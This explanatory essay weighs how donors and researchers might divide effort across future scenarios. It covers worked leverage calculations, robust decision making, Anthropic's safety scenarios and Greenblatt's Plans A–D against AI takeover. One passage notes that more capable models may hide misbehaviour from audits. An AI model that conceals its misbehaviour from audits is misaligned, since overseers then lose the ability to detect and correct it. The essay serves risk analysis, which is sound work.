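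Later risk can still matter when the donor compares different kinds of worlds. If the risk is 1% per century in easy worlds and 5% in hard ones, a saved easy world lasts 100 centuries on average and a saved hard world lasts 20.

### The running example with unequal values

Suppose, then, that the future is worth 1 in an easy world and 0.2 in a hard one, and call its value in a middling world v. Each tailored programme shifts the log-odds of survival by 0.2 in its own kind of world, and the general programme shifts them by 0.1 in all three. Multiplying each shift by probability × p(1 − p) and by the value of the future gives:

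- easy programme: 0.2 × 0.027 × 1 = 0.0054
- middling programme: 0.2 × 0.072 × v = 0.0144v
- hard programme: 0.2 × 0.019 × 0.2 = 0.00076
- general programme: 0.1 × (0.027 + 0.072v + 0.019 × 0.2) = 0.00308 + 0.0072v

The general programme is best when v is between about 0.32 and 0.43. Above that range the middling programme beats it, and below that range the easy programme does. These thresholds use the small-shift approximation; the exact curve puts them at about 0.27 and 0.41. The hard programme is never the best choice, and wouldn't be even if hard worlds were worth as much as easy ones.

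| Gain, in hundredths of an easy world's future | v = 0.2 | v = 0.4 | v = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy programme | **0.54** | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Middling programme | 0.29 | 0.58 | **0.86** |
| Hard programme | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| General programme | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.74 |

When the donor cared only about survival, the easy world had 23% of the leverage and the middling world 61%. If the donor also cares how good the future would be, and it would be bad enough in middling worlds, the easy world has more leverage, even though a donation still saves humanity far more often in middling worlds.

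Using average flourishing as a shortcut would mislead this donor too. If v is 0.4, the average surviving world is worth 0.79, because two-thirds of surviving worlds are easy. But the worlds the general programme saves are mostly middling and average only 0.51. Multiplying the gain in survival by 0.79 would overstate the programme's value by more than half. It would also make the programme look too good compared with work on flourishing, which could match the programme's true value by making every surviving world better by about 0.015.

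Nobody can estimate v precisely, and a donor might reasonably put it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. But each programme's gain either rises linearly with v or doesn't depend on it, so the donor can use the average value of v. If 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the middling programme is best, although it would be a poor choice if v were 0.2.

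## Choosing a method and combining the two

The donor can now weigh one kind of world against another, but still needs a list of interventions to compare and a plan detailed enough to carry out. Conditioning on survival is good at producing the list and fixing a scenario is good at producing the plan, so it makes sense to use both, in this order:

1. Suppose that humanity survived, list the ways it could have happened, and collect the features that are unusually common in surviving worlds. These are the candidates.
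2. Drop the supposition and test each candidate for causation. Name a mechanism, and ask what the candidate would do in a world that would not have produced it.
3. Weigh the worlds. For each remaining candidate, multiply the probability of each kind of world by the gain in survival there and by how good its future would be, then add up the results.
4. Fix the one or two scenarios that contribute most to the winner's total, and write out the plan inside them with dates, costs and people.
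5. Try the finished plan in the scenarios left out, and change it if it fails somewhere that matters.

The donor worried about pandemics might come up with a monitoring network, a stockpile of respirators and a treaty on dangerous research at the first step. The donor drops the treaty at the second step if they decide that only governments that would have behaved well anyway will sign it. Suppose the donor then favours respirators at the third step, mostly because of worlds where masks can stop the virus but hospitals run short of them. The donor writes out such an outbreak month by month, and notices that respirators expire after some years and that nobody has agreed to pay for new ones.

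That sends the donor back to step 3, because a stockpile that lapses helps only if the outbreak comes early. A new forecast does too, since it changes the probabilities but not the candidates. If the written plan turns out to need something that doesn't exist yet, as the AI Futures Project found with the technology for checking compliance with a treaty, the donor should test it as a new candidate at step 2. If something happens that would have been very surprising on every story in the list, the donor should go back to step 1, because the list is probably missing a story.

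### When one method is enough

Fixing a scenario is enough under the conditions given earlier, for instance when the same action is best in every scenario. It is also enough when someone else has already chosen the scenario. For example, a hospital manager with a legal duty to prepare for pandemic flu needs a good plan for flu and doesn't need to work out what would most help humanity survive.

Conditioning on survival is enough when the donor only wants ideas. For example, a foundation inviting research proposals could publish its list of candidates and let applicants argue for them. But the method is hardly ever enough to divide a budget, because the most common surviving worlds may be the ones that need the least help.

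As a shortcut, *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking at the paths to success in several scenarios and finding those that depend on the fewest conditions. On the essay's reading of a report that compares four AI scenarios, the best path by this test is to build an off switch and then halt AI development. Counting conditions is quick and discourages people from piling up assumptions, but it ignores how likely each condition is. Three independent conditions that are each 60% likely will all hold about 22% of the time, which is better than a single condition that is 10% likely.

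### Running a plan through many futures

Step 5 is easy to skip, but there is a well-developed method for it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They meant it for decisions where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the different futures are.

Analysts begin with a plan that somebody is already considering. They build a computer model, choose a plausible range for each uncertain factor, and run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of values. Then they look for the conditions in which the plan fails, revise it, and run it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

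Thousands of results are hard to read, so Benjamin Bryant and Lempert proposed summarising them with a method called scenario discovery (*Thinking Inside the Box*, 2010). A program trims thin slices off the range of one uncertain quantity after another, each time keeping the part where failures are most concentrated. This leaves a "box", a simple description of the futures where the plan tends to fail. Analysts judge a box by its coverage (the share of all failures it contains) and its density (the share of futures inside it that are failures).

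Suppose the donor's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated outbreaks. One box contains the outbreaks where the virus spreads for over a week before symptoms appear and fewer than half of countries share samples. If the plan fails in 150 of the 180 outbreaks in this box, the box has a coverage of 75% (150 of the 200 failures) and a density of 83% (150 of the 180 outbreaks). The box is a scenario, and the donor has good reason to plan for it even if it didn't seem likely enough to choose beforehand.

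In 2010, Lempert and David Groves reported a real application for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a dry part of Southern California. They found that the agency's plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The plan failed in fewer simulated futures if the agency monitored conditions and adapted as it went. It failed in fewer still if the agency also expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, and added efficiency measures and stormwater capture when shortages looked likely.

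Counting simulated futures doesn't show how probable each one is, so the remaining failures could still be quite likely. The agency also had two advantages over someone trying to prevent extinction. Engineers have good models of water supply, and a drying climate gives them years to notice and respond. Without a good model, planners can write a few scenarios by hand, which is a rougher method. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test policies against them. Five scenarios may be enough to expose a weakness in a policy, but they are too few to establish the range of conditions that cause it.

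Once analysts have found a box, they can ask how likely it would have to be for a different plan to be better. If the answer is 40%, people who can't agree whether the probability is 5% or 20% can still settle on a plan, because both estimates are below 40%.

### Three rules for choosing a programme

The running example shows how much depends on the rule the donor follows. Suppose all worlds have equally good futures. As before, each tailored programme shifts the log-odds of survival by 0.2 in its own kind of world, and the general programme shifts them by 0.1 in all three. A programme's regret in a given world is how far it falls short of the best programme for that world. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

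| Programme | Gain if easy | Gain if middling | Gain if hard | Expected gain | Largest regret | Smallest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Middling | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | **1.44** | **1.8** | 0 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 4.8 | 0 |
| General | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.475 | 1.18 | 2.4 | **0.475** |

A donor who maximises expected gain funds the middling programme. This rule is hard to argue with for someone who cares only about survival, because the expected gain is the rise in the overall chance of survival. Choosing the general programme to be safe would lower that chance by 0.26 points. The rule's weakness is that it needs probabilities, but rough ones are enough here. If the ratio between the probabilities of the easy and hard worlds stays the same, the middling programme beats the general one whenever the middling world's probability is above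 about 0.215.

Minimising the largest regret gives the same choice without any probabilities. This could suit a committee whose members disagree about which world they are in, because it limits how much the group gives up if any one of them turns out to be right. But the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the donor could also fund a new programme that adds 3 points in an easy world and nothing elsewhere. The middling programme's largest regret rises to 3, while the general programme's is still 2.4, so the donor should now switch to the general programme, even though the new programme has a larger regret than either and a lower expected gain.

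A donor who wants the smallest gain to be as large as possible would also choose the general programme, since it is the only one that helps in every world. Such caution makes sense against an opponent, such as a terrorist, who will look for whatever the donor left undefended. But the general programme guarantees a gain of less than half a point, and in a middling world it achieves only half of what the donor could have achieved. If the donor applies the same rule to the final chance of survival instead of the gain, the hard world is the worst case whatever they do, so they would choose the hard programme, which has the lowest expected gain of all.

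When a donor can give even rough probabilities, choosing by expected gain seems the best default. The regrets are still worth calculating, because a large regret shows where a mistake about the probabilities would lead to a much worse result.

### Causes that help in most futures

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, supports general work because it seems likely to do good in a wide range of scenarios, not out of caution. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he recommends causes such as cooperation, better institutions and philosophical reflection. He leaves out economic growth and most technology, because utilitarians focused on reducing suffering and those focused on increasing happiness both question whether faster technology is good overall.

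Tomasik begins by noting that an intervention that seems good can easily seem bad once we consider more of its effects. Safer seat belts save lives, but the people they save will eat many chickens and fish. Safer cars may also lead to more driving, which adds to climate change and could make politics less stable. Tomasik argues that many specific actions are about as likely to do harm as good, so their expected value is close to zero, and that robust causes are the best hope of doing better. This is his answer to the possible objection that preferring robust causes is just risk aversion.

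This would change the donor's decision. If the middling programme had a 40% chance of doing as much harm as the donor expected it to do good, its expected gain would fall from 1.44 points to 0.29. Even if the general programme had a 20% chance of backfiring in the same way, its expected gain would still be 0.71 points.

Tomasik also imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to help people centuries later. This person knows no game theory and hardly any modern economics or biology. They would almost certainly pick the wrong specific cause, but might correctly guess that peace and wisdom would matter. The example is convincing for guesses that have to hold for 200 years, but less so for a donor who expects the danger within five, since better institutions may take longer than that to have any effect. Tomasik accepts that anyone who can identify a specific area fairly precisely could have high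 leverage.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures much as the hypothetical donor did. It divides them by how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe, and describes a different job for the company in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | Anthropic's job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up useful applications and help with misuse and economic disruption |
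| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread them |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence of this and persuade the world not to build such systems |

Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios because it expected the research to make the most difference there, the same argument from leverage that favoured the middling world. It did not commit to any one scenario, and it wanted better tests of how safe a system is, partly to find out which scenario it was in. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence to rule it out.

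Work for one scenario in this portfolio can do harm in another. The company argued that safety research needs the most advanced models, and admitted that building them might bring dangerous technology closer. In the running example, the middling programme would have no expected gain if it also lowered the chance of survival in hard worlds by 3.6 percentage points, which is most of the 5% chance that humanity has there. A company that helps drive the race could plausibly cause a loss that large if the only way to survive in a pessimistic scenario is to stop building the most advanced models.

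Later statements still focus on the intermediate scenarios. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document in late 2025, judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but argues that this is weak evidence against the harder scenarios, because people can still check what today's systems do and developers have done little training on long tasks that reward gaining power. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, saying that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier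 Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Anthropic has also described what would make it change course. A post on its alignment blog proposes that developers keep auditing a model and retraining it when they find problems. If they keep failing in consistent ways, the post recommends that they change plans and explain why alignment seems intractable. Amodei goes further in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

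Setting such triggers in advance helps, but this one works only if developers see the failures. The researcher points out in the essay that the misbehaviour found so far has been easy to detect and that more capable models will probably hide it better. So the audits might find nothing in the scenario where the company most needs to stop.

### Plans sorted by political will

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) instead sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. In Plan A, countries agree to slow AI development for perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government works to extend American companies' lead, leaving one to three years for safety. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use its lead of some months for safety. In Plan D, the leading company is mostly unwilling to do so,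 and only a few of its staff take the danger seriously.

Greenblatt later helped to write the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, which uses similar plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the team's estimates. The second column below gives the range of probabilities that five authors assign to each plan happening, and the third gives Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under that plan. This is narrower than survival, since humanity might still be destroyed in some other way. The last column applies the leverage formula to the middle of each range, assuming that effort shifts the log-odds equally under every plan.

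| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Share of leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 9% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 21% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 19% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 36% |

Lifland is not at all confident in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The figures differ somewhat in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which gives Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening and reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%.

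The chances of avoiding takeover are fairly close to one half under every plan, so the leverage depends mostly on which plan is likeliest. Plan D is therefore the natural scenario for someone who can't affect politics, such as an engineer at a leading company. A campaigner needs a different calculation, because they are trying to change political will. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points. Shifting the log-odds by 0.1 within Plan D would raise it by 0.7 points, so a campaign would have to move about 1.5 points of probability to do as much good. This assumes that a slowdown won by a narrow campaign would work as well as one that governments had wanted all along.

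One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought people should put most of their effort into preparing for unlikely, lucky futures, such as one where political will suddenly appears. With the figures in the table, this would be justified only if effort shifted the log-odds about ten times as far in Plan A as elsewhere. But the commenter put the chance of disaster at 98% if AI research continues much as it has. If the chance of avoiding takeover were only 2% under the other four plans and still 72% under Plan A, Plan A would have just over half of the leverage. The commenter also doubted that Plan A was strong enough, because it doesn't stop researchers from publishing more efficient algorithms.

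Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, have since made a detailed plan for one of these scenarios. Their roadmap, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises, describes what a responsible company should work on in a Plan C world and which decisions should change if events turn out differently. Plan C isn't the most likely plan, but a company in a Plan D world would probably ignore the advice.

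### Dividing the scenarios among people

A donor acting alone has to choose one programme, but a community can fund several, and it gains from doing so because each programme has diminishing returns. Suppose six donors have the same budget, and each further budget spent on a programme adds half as much as the one before. If each donor does what would be best for a lone donor, all six fund the middling programme and together raise the chance of survival by about 2.8 percentage points. If two donors fund the middling programme, two fund the general programme, and the other two split between the easy and hard programmes, they raise it by about 4.9 percentage points.

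The sixth donor should therefore fund the hard programme, which was the worst choice for anyone acting alone. That would add 0.38 points, while a third budget for the middling programme would add 0.36. Similarly, Tomasik would rather have 1,000 papers on future suffering and 1,000 on dung beetles than 1,001 on future suffering and none on dung beetles.

Differences in skill are another reason to spread out. Someone who could get four times as much out of the hard programme would add 1.52 points, so they should choose it even before anyone has funded the middling one. They can then assume in their daily work that the world is hard, because their programme is meant for that case, but they should drop the assumption when deciding whether to change jobs.

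To divide the work like this, people need to know what others are already funding, and to agree roughly on which scenarios matter and how likely they are. They also need a way to object when a project for one scenario would do damage in another, or they will undermine each other's work. Finally, somebody has to notice when a new forecast means that people should move to different work.

The donors could get most of the benefit without talking to each other. If each of the six drew lots, with a one-in-three chance of funding the middling programme, one in three for the general, and one in six for each of the others, they would add about 4.2 points on average. They would still need to know the right proportions, and a lottery ignores differences in skill.

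This division works because only one of the scenarios will happen. By contrast, *The Three Filters*, by Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, describes three dangers that humanity has to survive: war between nuclear powers racing to build superintelligence, misaligned AI that kills everyone, and permanent dictatorship by whoever controls the AI. Amadori argues that a plan for survival has to deal with all three, and that almost every plan fails to deal with at least one. He thinks only international coordination to stop or slow the race, together with wide public understanding of the risks, deals with them all.

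A specialist in one danger can still help if the others are survivable. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each of three dangers, its overall chance is 12.5%, and raising one of the three to 60% makes it 15%. But the community as a whole needs to focus much more on the danger humanity is least likely to survive. If the chances are 20%, 80% and 80%, adding 10 points to the lowest raises the overall chance by 6.4 points, while adding 10 to either of the others raises it by 1.6. A community that neglects one of several alternative scenarios loses only the gains it could have made in that scenario, but its work on other dangers may achieve nothing if it neglects one that humanity has to survive.
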